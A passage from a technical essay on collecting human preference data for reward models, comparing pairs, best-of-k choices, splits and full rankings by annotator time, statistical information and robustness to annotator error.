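The column for *r* = 0 is the case that voting theory normally studies, in which a voter already has her preferences and the questioner only has to find out what they are. This assumption makes sense for many elections. The Irish voters in Lu and Boutilier's data could learn about 12 candidates during the campaign, and needed to do so only once. But an annotator gets new responses with each prompt, and has no opinion about them until she has read them.

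Rereading can also reverse the slight advantage that Zimet and colleagues found for spreading questions equally across voters. Suppose an annotator splits eight responses in half, works on something else while others answer, and then returns to split each half again. If she has forgotten the responses, she has to reread all eight. At *r* = 5, that adds 40 units to a task that would have taken at most 57, which could easily cancel out the benefit of waiting for the other answers.

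Lu and Boutilier's regret-based strategy has the same problem, because it chooses the next voter and question after every answer. Drummond and Boutilier's work on matching markets is closer to annotation. They counted the interviews that participants needed to form preferences, and annotators similarly need to read responses to form theirs.

Some research on reward models still measures the budget in comparisons alone. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated several ways of choosing pairs from 100 items, including some inspired by voting rules. Most of the methods used around 550 comparisons, compared with 4,950 for all pairs. Each item then appears 11 times on average, so if the items were texts, the annotators would do 1,100 readings. Some of the methods borrow from Swiss-system chess tournaments, where players meet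 opponents with similar scores. These methods choose new pairs after each round, so an annotator can't read a group of texts once and answer everything about them. The best method in the study may still be worth using, but counting only comparisons underestimates the time and money it would take for long texts.

### When an AI model does the judging

Many developers no longer ask people for most of these judgments. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lists several open models, including Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, whose developers used preference data labelled by AI judges. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used pairs that needed no judge. They took one response from a large model and one from a much smaller model in the same family, and assumed the large model's response was better.

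AI judges make it practical to use formats that would waste a person's time. Melikidze and colleagues tested one method that scores all 30 responses to a prompt and keeps only the best and the worst as a training pair, so a human annotator would have to read 30 texts to produce one pair. Another method they tested scores four responses and keeps two.

People can have a large effect on the result even when AI judges do nearly all of the labelling, so saving annotators' time could still matter. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* put fewer than 500,000 pairs through full human verification and selected tens of millions more automatically. The human-verified pairs made up only a couple of percent of the final data, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes most of the improvement in performance to the human work.

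The price advantage of AI judges depends on the model. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that people labelled comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers together cost £0.41 per example. The estimated cost of using an AI model, assuming about 10,000 tokens per example, was at most a quarter of a cent if the researchers ran the model themselves, and 36 cents with the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro. Both tasks were simpler than comparing responses. AI companies charge by the token, so long texts raise the cost of AI labels too.

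When an AI label costs a cent or two, as in the pipeline of Banerjee and colleagues, each label avoided saves very little money. The savings are much larger when the judgment requires an expert. If a legal document takes ten minutes to read, a better format that avoids one rereading saves $21 of a lawyer's time at the lower of the two rates Yang and colleagues used, and $167 at the higher.

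## What rankings and partial rankings teach a reward model

An annotator who has read eight responses to a prompt can name the best one, split them into a better half and a worse half, or rank them all. Each option takes more judgments than the one before, and whether the extra judgments are worth paying for depends on how much they improve the reward model.

### Pairs per minute

The usual way to compare such answers is to count the pairs of items each one puts in order. The table shows these counts alongside the time each answer takes, using the reading and judging times estimated earlier for summaries of a book passage.

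| Answer | Judgments, at most | Pairs settled | Minutes | Pairs per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate pairs | 4 | 4 | 16.0 | 0.25 |
| Best of eight | 7 | 7 | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| One split | 13 | 16 | 12.4 | 1.3 |
| Two rounds of splits | 16 | 24 | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| Full ranking | 17 | 28 | 14.1 | 2.0 |

The second round takes at most three more judgments because the comparisons used to make the first split already determine much of the order within each half. A third round completes the ranking.

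A full ranking gives the most pairs for the time it takes. Going from one split to a full ranking adds 12 pairs in less than two more minutes. Some pairs are more useful than others, though, which this count doesn't reflect.

### How an answer enters training

The simplest method breaks a ranking into pairs and adds up the Bradley-Terry loss for each. If an annotator puts {a, b} above {c, d}, the developers train on a over c, a over d, b over c and b over d, and skip the two pairs she left unranked. Training then raises or lowers each response's score according to how many more or fewer comparisons it won than the reward model predicted. For a full ranking, a response's number of wins is its Borda score.

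The Plackett-Luce model handles a ranking as a whole. It assumes that the annotator chooses the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Write *v*ₐ for *e* raised to the reward of response a, and likewise for the others. The probability of the ranking a, b, c, d is

$$P(a \succ b \succ c \succ d) = \frac{v_a}{v_a+v_b+v_c+v_d} \cdot \frac{v_b}{v_b+v_c+v_d} \cdot \frac{v_c}{v_c+v_d}$$

and the loss is minus its logarithm. With two responses this is the Bradley-Terry model. The first factor alone is the probability that the annotator names a as the best of the four, as *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) sets out, so a best-of-eight answer enters training as a single factor.

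An ordered partition leaves some of the order open. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) treats a partial order as the event that the full ranking is any one of those that fit it. Four rankings fit {a, b} over {c, d}, since each group can be in either order. Once a and b have gone, the probabilities of c before d and d before c add up to 1, so only the order inside the top group matters:

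$$P(\{a,b\} \succ \{c,d\}) = \frac{v_a}{V}\cdot\frac{v_b}{v_b+v_c+v_d} + \frac{v_b}{V}\cdot\frac{v_a}{v_a+v_c+v_d}, \qquad V = v_a+v_b+v_c+v_d$$

If *v* is 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four responses, this gives 0.20 + 0.17 = 0.37.

Splitting eight responses in half needs 24 terms, one for each order of the top four. A computer can easily handle that many, but a top group of 20 would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (2020) develops a faster way to fit the model for groups of that size.

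### Why 28 pairs are worth fewer than 28 labels

If an annotator ranking eight responses overrates one because of its confident tone, the error biases all seven pairs that contain it, so it can't average out as it could across seven separate comparisons. The pairs in a ranking also constrain one another, because rankings are transitive.

Multiplying Bradley-Terry probabilities treats the comparisons implied by a ranking as independent, which they aren't. If four responses are equally good, each of the six ways to split them into a better two and a worse two has probability 1/6, but multiplying the probabilities of the four implied comparisons gives 1/16. For a full ranking of eight equally good responses, the product counts 28 bits of information, although the ranking can hold at most 15.3.

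When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model, they found that shuffling all the pairs from their contractors' rankings into one dataset made the model overfit in a single pass, so it fit the training examples but did worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

Fisher information gives a fairer exchange rate. It is the standard statistical measure of how tightly an answer pins down unknown quantities, which here are the rewards. Under the Plackett-Luce model, choosing the best of *k* equally good responses carries as much information as 2(1 − 1/*k*) separate comparisons. However many responses the annotator looks at, then, naming the best is never worth more than two comparisons. A full ranking of eight is a choice from eight, then from seven, and so on down to two, which adds up to 10.6. The same calculation works for splits:

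| Answer | Implied pairs | Worth in separate comparisons | Worth per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate pairs | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Best of eight | 7 | 1.75 | 0.18 |
| One split | 16 | 6.4 | 0.52 |
| Two rounds of splits | 24 | 9.4 | 0.69 |
| Full ranking | 28 | 10.6 | 0.75 |

The full ranking is still better than separate pairs, but its advantage falls from eightfold to threefold. Naming the best of eight is now slightly worse value than judging four separate pairs.

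These figures assume that the responses are equally good and that the annotator chooses from the top down. After the first split, ordering the bottom four adds 3.8 comparisons' worth of information, while ordering the top four adds only 0.3. The two numbers would swap if the annotator worked upwards, removing the worst response each time, so they are a poor guide to which half is worth ranking.

When the responses differ in quality, the distance between them also matters. The 16 pairs that a first split settles are four places apart in the ranking on average, while the 12 it leaves open are only 1.7 places apart. The first split settles one of the seven pairs of neighbours, the second round settles two, and the last round settles the other four.

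Pairs of responses that are far apart in reward are useful mainly early in training. Suppose neighbouring responses differ by 1 in reward and the reward model has roughly learned this. It already gives the better of two responses four places apart a 98% chance of being preferred, so confirming that choice changes the model by only 0.02 on the scale used earlier for updates, compared with 0.27 for two neighbours. A developer with a weak reward model could get most of what it needs from first splits, but improving a good model requires the close pairs that splits leave until last. Annotators probably also get those pairs wrong most often.

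The choice of loss matters less than the choice of question annotators are asked. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, training on all implied pairs and training on the Plackett-Luce likelihood both converge, but the likelihood makes better use of the data once there is a lot of it. The same Fisher calculation shows that, for equally good responses, training on pairs needs about 4% more rankings to match the likelihood when each ranking has three responses, 9% more with five and 13% more with eight.

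Longer rankings were harder to justify in theory. According to *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the guarantees in several earlier papers, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, don't improve as rankings get longer and can get worse.

### Experiments with ranked lists

Most of the experiments come from robotics, where an annotator compares short clips of a robot's behaviour instead of texts. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present SeqRank, which uses ordinary comparison queries but reuses clips. In one version, the annotator compares each new clip with the previous one. In the other, she compares it with the best so far, so a new clip that wins also ranks above every clip the previous best had beaten. With many clips, the average number of preference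 pairs per answer approaches 1.39 for the first version and 2 for the second.

They tested both versions on simulated robots, giving every method the same number of answers, calculated from the true reward. Across six tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, the average success rate was 66% with separate pairs, 67% when each clip was compared with the previous one, and 82% when it was compared with the best so far. Extra pairs alone can't explain the rise to 82%, because comparing each clip with the previous one produced 39% more pairs and gained almost nothing. Comparing every clip with a strong one may matter more, since the reward model can then learn what separates good behaviour from very good behaviour.

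The 35 people who tried the methods also preferred comparing each new clip with the best so far, rating their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.20 for separate pairs. Each question showed them one new clip instead of two, which roughly halves the viewing if they remember the best one. Five of them trained a simulated running robot from scratch with 200 answers, and it earned 48% more reward with this method than with separate pairs.

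Hwang and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward model's error that takes dependence between pairs into account. It contains the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta + 1}{S}}$$

where *S* is the number of pairs and Δ is the largest number of other pairs that any one pair depends on. In a full ranking of eight, each pair shares a response with 12 others. The factor therefore treats the 28 pairs like about two independent labels (28/13), while four separate pairs count as four. A worst-case bound like this is far more pessimistic than the 10.6 from Fisher information, but neither supports counting all 28.

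*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents LiRE, a method that builds complete rankings. LiRE adds one new clip at a time to the list, using binary search to find its place. The annotator may also call two clips equal. By default, each list uses 100 answers from the annotator, which yields about 11 pairs per answer, compared with 2.2 for SeqRank in the same experiments.

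LiRE also changes the formula that turns rewards into choice probabilities. In place of *e* raised to the reward, it uses the reward itself, kept positive. The order of the clips stays the same, but the gaps between the best ones get wider. The success rates with 500 simulated answers separate the two changes:

| Questions and formula | Close a box | Turn a dial | Pull a lever |
|---|---|---|---|
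| Separate pairs, Bradley-Terry | 10% | 50% | 51% |
| Ranked lists, Bradley-Terry | 23% | 66% | 58% |
| Separate pairs, new formula | 11% | 77% | 70% |
| Ranked lists, new formula | 52% | 79% | 96% |

Lists helped on all three tasks with either formula, though they added only 2 points on dial-turning once the formula had changed. On two of the three tasks, changing the formula helped more than changing the questions. In a small test with real human answers, one of the researchers gave 200 answers per method on a single button-pressing task. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the robot succeeded 38% of the time with separate pairs, 41% with SeqRank and 78% with ranked lists.

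A reward model also learns more from a ranking than from a single choice from the same set. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) tested this with simulated users who saw three or five options per question in a driving game and a lunar landing game. A method that used the user's full ranking learned the true reward faster than one that used only the user's favourite. Ranking three options did as well as picking the best of five. This is roughly as expected, since by the exchange rate above, ranking three is worth 2.3 comparisons and picking the best of five is worth 1.6. Ranking three also suits annotators who have to read the options, because three texts take less time to read than five.

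The most direct test of the loss itself used no human answers. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had the AI model GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. They trained one reward model on the Plackett-Luce likelihood of each ranking and another on the pairs each ranking implies. They trained a third on ordinary pairwise comparisons, using as many comparisons as there were rankings. They ran each combination five times on each of three tasks.

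Averaged over all tasks and list lengths, the success rates were 52% for the Plackett-Luce likelihood, 54% for implied pairs and 55% for plain pairs. The two losses differed sizeably only on the button-pressing task with five images (26% against 7%), and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues describe the likelihood more favourably in their abstract, saying that on each task at least one list length performs as well as or better than the other methods, but with three list lengths the likelihood has three chances per task to do so.

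Five runs are too few to detect an advantage worth 4% to 9% of the data, so the tie between the two losses is unsurprising. Choi and colleagues also found that the pairwise loss usually worked better than the ranking likelihood on their lists. It is more surprising that a ranking of five images, which implies ten pairs, did no better than a single pair. The AI model may have ranked larger sets less accurately, or the number of labels may not have limited the robots' performance.

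### Longer rankings or more prompts

A full ranking of eight responses may be more than a reward model needs, because annotators could use the same time to make shorter rankings on more prompts. The table shows what 100 hours of annotation would produce at the reading and judging times used above. The first pair of columns includes 2.5 minutes per prompt for reading a passage, and the second pair includes no time for reading the prompt.

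| Responses ranked per prompt | Long prompt: prompts covered | Long prompt: worth in comparisons | Short prompt: prompts covered | Short prompt: worth in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 2,600 | 2,070 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 880 | 3,400 | 1,400 | 5,300 |
| 8 | 420 | 4,500 | 520 | 5,400 |

With short prompts, ranking eight responses instead of four adds almost nothing to the total information and covers about a third as many prompts, so there seems to be no good reason to do it. With long prompts there is a trade-off, since ranking eight responses gives a third more information but covers half as many prompts.

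How much the number of prompts matters depends on how far lessons carry over from one to another. A hundred answers about South African politics can show a reward model a lot about what makes a good political answer and very little about what makes a good recipe. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, work out the effect for reward models trained on numerical scores. When developers choose the reward model from a finite list of candidates and train on score differences within each prompt, the bound on its squared error has the form

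$$\frac{A}{\text{prompts}} + \frac{B}{\text{prompts} \times \text{responses per prompt}}$$

where *A* depends on the size of the rewards and *B* also depends on the noise in the scores. Extra responses shrink only the second term. Beyond some point they are wasted, because the first term falls only with more prompts.

The first term disappears if the true reward is a weighted sum of the model's features and there are enough prompts to cover those features. The main part of the error then depends only on the total number of scored responses, so a developer can collect them from many prompts or few. Real reward models are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, and these results concern scores instead of rankings, so they give a reason to favour more prompts but not a specific number.

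The LiRE results seem to contradict this, but the experiment doesn't test the trade-off that developers of language models face. When Choi and colleagues divided 500 answers into lists of different lengths, the success rate at pulling a lever rose from 70% with separate pairs to 99% with a single long list, even though long lists contain fewer clips. Every clip came from a robot attempting the same task, which is like having a single prompt, so longer lists somewhat reduced the variety of clips but couldn't reduce the variety of tasks.

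### What order leaves out

A reward model needs to learn how far apart responses are in value, but even a perfect ranking gives only their order. The rewards 10, 9 and 0 produce the same ranking as 10, 1 and 0, yet a policy trained on them would behave differently. Suppose the policy can either write the middle response every time or gamble, with an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble averages 5, while the middle response earns 9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the policy should gamble only in the second case.

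The Bradley-Terry model estimates the reward gap between two responses from how often the better one loses. If annotators prefer a to b nine times out of ten, the best-fitting gap is log 9, about 2.2. If a always wins, there is no best-fitting gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.02 at a gap of 4 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The Plackett-Luce loss has the same problem with a ranking that never varies.

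This situation is common in reward modelling because most pairs get only one label, so the winner has won every time. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, it arises whenever some set of weights puts every training pair in the right order. Doubling those weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss. Hwang and colleagues assume error-free answers, which guarantees that such weights exist, and use this to show that the training loss falls quickly. But the same guarantee means that no finite weights minimise the loss. In practice, the gaps then depend on when the developers stop training and how strongly they penalise large weights, neither of which reflects what annotators think.

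Near-certain preferences are also a problem, because small changes in them can greatly change the Bradley-Terry model's other predictions. Suppose a and c each beat b 99% of the time. The model then predicts that a will beat c 50% of the time. If a's record against b rises to 99.9%, that prediction jumps to 91%, even though nobody has compared a with c. Katkuri and colleagues cite a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that the Plackett-Luce model, when applied to longer lists, is also sensitive to such changes, but less so than the Bradley-Terry model.

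LiRE's formula change is evidence that the size of the reward gaps between clips matters in practice. The change widened the gaps between good clips while keeping the same questions and the same order, and the success rate on a dial-turning task rose from 50% to 77%.

Developers could measure a gap by asking several people about the same pair. If seven out of ten prefer a, the estimated gap is 0.85 with a standard error of about 0.7, so even after ten people have read both responses, the estimate could easily be off by 100%.

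Feedback that records how much better one response is, known as cardinal feedback, gets at the gap directly. Recent work mostly takes it from AI models. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, train image generators on groups of images that a reward model has scored. They convert the scores in each group to shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for higher scores, and subtract the average share. An image with a positive result becomes more likely, and one with a negative result becomes less likely. With four images and their formula at its simplest setting, the second-best image gets:

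| Scores | Result for the second-best image |
|---|---|
| 3, 2.9, 0, 0 | +0.20 |
| 3, 0.1, 0, 0 | −0.20 |

A ranking can't distinguish these two groups. The method also gives every image a finite target, so no gap can grow without limit. Wang and colleagues report that the method outperformed established preference-based methods on two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Some prompts attract higher scores than others whatever the response, a problem that comparisons avoid. Lee and colleagues remove this effect by training on the differences between scores for the same prompt, which keeps the gaps and discards the overall level. They compared the two approaches on 800 training prompts, with labels from three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, training on differences led to significantly better choices of response for all three. At 512 responses,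 it reduced the shortfall from the best available choice by 10% to 24%. Human annotators will never score 64 responses to a prompt, so this advantage may not apply to human scores.

People can also give cardinal feedback. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, lists "scaled comparisons" as a way to train a robot, alongside pairs, best-of-many choices and rankings. Stiennon and colleagues collected something similar with a nine-point scale. Ratings have the drawbacks that Ziegler and colleagues found, but an annotator who has just ranked eight responses could instead mark each of the seven gaps between neighbours as small or large. At five seconds a mark, this would add about 35 seconds to a 14-minute task.

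## What wrong answers do to structured queries

Most elicitation theory assumes that a voter's answers are correct, so the questioner can safely infer further preferences from each one. Annotators are less reliable than this, often disagreeing with one another and sometimes with themselves. A method that infers many preferences from a few answers can therefore infer many wrong ones from a few mistakes.

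### How often annotators agree

Developers usually measure reliability by giving the same comparison to two people. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way of generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on almost 80% of 300 comparisons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online workers judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and they matched the existing labels only 56% of the time. Most earlier figures for pairs lie between these two:

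| What people judged | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses, with ties allowed | almost 80% | *TaP* |
| Responses, by annotators hired separately from the main group | 77% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Responses, by the annotators who produced the training data | 73% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Two summaries | 72% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Two responses, against existing labels | 56% | Wu |
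| Best of four summaries, researchers against annotators | 46% | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Best of four continuations, researchers against annotators | 38% | Ziegler and colleagues |

Random choices would agree 25% of the time in the last two rows. Agreement also depends on how close the options are. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest.

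Filtering can make published agreement figures look much better. Weighted Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) reports 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, with every annotation included. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports 0.89 for a later dataset, but that figure uses only the three annotations that agreed most out of the three to five collected per pair, and it excludes pairs where even those three differed widely. The annotators were also recruited strictly, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

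### Slips and lasting disagreement

Two annotators may disagree because one of them slipped or because they want different things. Asking one person the same question twice helps distinguish these causes. Suppose each annotator repeats her own answer 85% of the time, but two annotators agree only 73% of the time. If slips are independent and equally common, their underlying preferences must differ on about 17% of pairs. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which studies what people want robots to do unprompted, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios to every participant for this purpose.

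In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. If errors are independent, each judgment matches the person's underlying preference about 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With only 75 comparisons, the 68% could easily be off by 10 points. A change to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so outright reversals may have occurred in fewer than 32% of comparisons.

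People who first called a response "slightly better" repeated their choice 59% of the time, compared with 74% for "much better". The difference is in the expected direction, but 74% is low for a strong preference. Some errors seem to have little to do with how close the responses are in quality.

Some answers may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of an identical prompt and response differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as ratings given without a real opinion and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.

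Other evidence points to lasting differences between annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, excluding pairs where every preference was slight. They attributed most of these disagreements to matters of taste, such as length and format, or to vague prompts. But they inferred the reasons by reading the responses, and annotators could have made mistakes even where they had good reason to disagree. Stiennon and colleagues reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that many disagreements about summaries don't last.

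People can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on form and meaning. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, in the opposite order, every rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. The correlation between different annotators' ratings was only 0.45 for meaning.

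### Four responses and three questions

Suppose four responses, a, b, c and d, have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and an annotator answers according to the Plackett-Luce model. She orders two neighbours correctly 73% of the time. For the full ranking, she has to choose a from all four, then b from three, then c from two:

$$0.64 \times 0.67 \times 0.73 = 0.31$$

The split is correct if a and b take the first two places in either order, which has probability 0.43 + 0.20 = 0.63. This makes the split right about twice as often as the full ranking. This level of noise is realistic, since two such annotators would agree on 72% of randomly chosen pairs, the same rate that Stiennon and colleagues measured.

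A wrong split can still be mostly right:

| Her split | Probability | Implied pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} over {c, d} | 63% | 4 of 4 |
| {a, c} over {b, d} | 22% | 3 of 4 |
| {a, d} over {b, c} | 8% | 2 of 4 |
| {b, c} over {a, d} | 5% | 2 of 4 |
| {b, d} over {a, c} | 2% | 1 of 4 |
| {c, d} over {a, b} | under 1% | 0 of 4 |

The most common mistake in a split swaps only the middle two responses. It wrongly puts c over b, but it correctly puts a over b and d, and c over d. On average, 86% of the pairs implied by a split are right. The full ranking is wrong more than two-thirds of the time, but on average 82% of its six pairs are right. For training a reward model, these averages are more informative than how often the whole answer is perfect.

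Wrong answers about close pairs still do harm. Wu trained reward models after reversing 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF. Reversing the closest pairs flipped 40% of a small model's preferences, compared with 23% for the clearest pairs. This probably overstates the damage from annotators' mistakes, because Wu reversed every close pair, which consistently trains the model on the wrong preference. An annotator who gets 27% of close pairs wrong still labels most of them correctly.

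### Why an early mistake lasts

With repeated splits, the second round only orders responses within each half, so later answers cannot correct a wrong first split. In the four-response example, the first split is wrong 37% of the time. Even if the annotator answered every later question correctly, the final ranking would be right only 63% of the time, although on average 91% of its pairs would be right.

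The harm from an early mistake depends on which responses it misplaces. Suppose eight responses are numbered from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). If the annotator puts response 5 in the top half instead of response 4 and makes no other mistakes, the final ranking is 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8, and only one of its 28 pairs is wrong. But if she misreads response 1 and puts it in the lower half, 5 takes its place in the top half. Even if she then ranks 1 first in the lower half, the final ranking is 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6, 7, 8. This gives four wrong training pairs, all of which lower the score of the best response.

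Transitive closure adds every preference that follows from the answers. This doesn't necessarily make individual pairs less accurate. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a pair taken from a full ranking is exactly as likely to be right as a direct comparison of the same two responses. But errors in pairs that share a response are correlated, so they don't average out.

If slips affected only close pairs, an annotator would very rarely put response 5 above response 1. The retest figure of 74% for strong preferences suggests that real annotators make such mistakes more often. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulated both kinds of annotator for robot tasks. One followed the Bradley-Terry model, and the other gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the choice was. Existing learning methods often did poorly with either one.

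Annotators may not notice their own mistakes either. Wu asked participants to choose between two responses and then explain their choice, but in 200 cases secretly showed them the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the time. They couldn't see the other response while explaining, so an annotator who could see all eight texts might do better.

### Asking again

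The simplest remedy is to repeat a question and take the majority answer. If the answers are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the majority is right this often:

| Answers collected | Reward gap of 1 | Reward gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 88% | 99% |
| 11 | 95% | 99.9% |

Close pairs therefore take a lot of repetition. The answers also have to be independent, and an annotator who has just compared two responses will probably remember what she chose. Asking other people avoids this, but each of them has to read the texts. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If slips caused all the disagreement and everyone, including the researchers, slipped equally often, the majority would still agree with the researchers only about 78% of the time. We can't tell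 from the increase how much of the disagreement was due to slips, because a majority vote also averages out differences in taste.

Repeating a question doesn't remove errors that lean in one direction. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. Repeating a question in the same words could reproduce an error caused by its wording every time.

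Splits can be checked with less effort. Once the annotator has ranked both halves, the questioner can ask her to compare the worst response in the top half with the best one in the lower half. If the order within each half is right, a wrong split always puts these two in the wrong order. In the example with the misread response, she would compare 5 with 1. If she now prefers 1, the questioner can have her compare it with 4, 3 and 2 and then move it into place. The check takes one extra judgment, or four if it finds this mistake, and no new reading, since she has already read all the texts.

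Queries could also let annotators call two responses equal instead of guessing. On a difficult walking task in *B-Pref*, training worked better when the simulated annotator marked similar clips as equal than when it always picked the better one. The uncertain middle group in Drummond and Boutilier's method could hold such ties, but a split into halves of fixed size doesn't allow them.

### Sorting when repeating a question doesn't help

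*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies the harder case in which the questioner gets only one useful answer for each pair. It assumes that errors are independent and that each answer is right with probability at least ½ + γ, where γ > 0. The questioner looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. She can't expect to recover the exact order, because the only direct evidence about two neighbouring items is a single unreliable answer.

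But she can get close to the true ranking. With high probability, no item is more than a constant times log *n* places out of position, and the total error across all *n* items grows only in proportion to *n*. A version of the method needs only about *n* log *n* questions, as sorting does without errors. It adds one item at a time and then rearranges the list to reduce the contradictions. The earlier ranking was already close to the truth, so no item has to move far, and the computer can search nearby positions instead of all possible rankings. Every earlier placement can still be revised, unlike with repeated splits.

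The problem is easier if repeated answers are independent, because the questioner can run an ordinary sort and ask each question a number of times proportional to log *n*. This recovers the exact order with high probability. It takes around *n*(log *n*)² questions, and more sophisticated methods reduce that to *n* log *n*. In *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009), Braverman and Mossel show that the most likely ranking is also close to the true one when the data are whole rankings with errors.

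These guarantees are for very long lists. When answers are right 73% of the time, the constant in the 2007 proof allows items to be out of place by about 190 positions on average, so the bound is no use for ranking eight responses. Even with short lists, though, it is safer to find the ranking that best fits all the answers than to let one answer rule out later questions.

### Just sort it, several times

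*Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) studies how quicksort, a common sorting method, behaves when answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Quicksort picks a random item as a pivot and compares every other item with it, dividing them into those that beat the pivot and those that lose to it. It then repeats the process within each group. This resembles repeated splitting, and an early mistake is just as permanent, but the answers determine the group sizes.

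They prove that the damage from wrong answers is limited. The two items in each wrong answer are some distance apart in the true ranking, and the total displacement, the number of places by which all items together are out of position, is at most twice the sum of these distances. A wrong answer about neighbours therefore adds at most 2 places, while one about items four places apart can add 8. Under Bradley-Terry noise, wrong answers about items far apart, which can do the most damage, are also rarer.

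If the average reward gap between neighbours is 1/λ, the total displacement after one quicksort is at most on the order of λ²*n*. No method that compares each pair at most once can make the displacement grow more slowly with *n*. The proof uses Ailon's earlier result that quicksort orders any two items correctly with the same probability as a direct comparison, even if it never compares them.

For a nearly exact ranking, Maystre and Grossglauser combine many quicksorts, using a number of comparisons that grows like λ²*n*(log *n*)⁶. Choosing pairs at random takes a number proportional to at least *n*². The first expression grows more slowly, but with λ = 1 and no other constants it only becomes smaller at about 24 million items. Their practical method is simpler:

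1. Sort the items, then sort them again from scratch, until the budget runs out.
2. Keep every direct comparison and its answer.
3. Discard the rankings that the sorts produced.
4. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to the direct comparisons, and rank the items by their estimated rewards.

The third step keeps an early mistake from spreading. A wrong answer counts as only one comparison among many in the final calculation, and comparisons from later sorts with different pivots can outweigh it. The sorts are still useful because the pairs they compare tend to be informative.

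Maystre and Grossglauser tested this on data from 5,000 people who had each ranked 10 out of 100 kinds of sushi. Each answer came from a randomly chosen person, so many of the apparent errors were differences in taste. After one complete sort, the method was as accurate as Bayesian methods that calculate which comparison should be most informative. It chose 10,000 pairs in a fraction of a second, while the Bayesian methods took several hours. Maystre and Grossglauser also simulated answers about 6,120 animated images, and repeated merge sorts needed about half as many comparisons as random pairs to reach the same accuracy.

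Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos got much worse results from quicksort in their simulations and left it out of their main comparison. But they gave items Borda scores after each sort instead of fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the direct answers. Their usual budget was also too small for one complete quicksort of 100 items, which takes about 650 comparisons on average even without errors. Their result is a reason for caution about small budgets, but it doesn't test the method that Maystre and Grossglauser recommend.

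For eight responses, the same approach would mean training on the 17 or fewer comparisons the annotator made in a merge sort, and leaving out the pairs whose order was inferred from them. This works when the developers can see each comparison. If she ranks the responses in her head, they receive only the finished ranking.

### Judgments that don't fit a ranking

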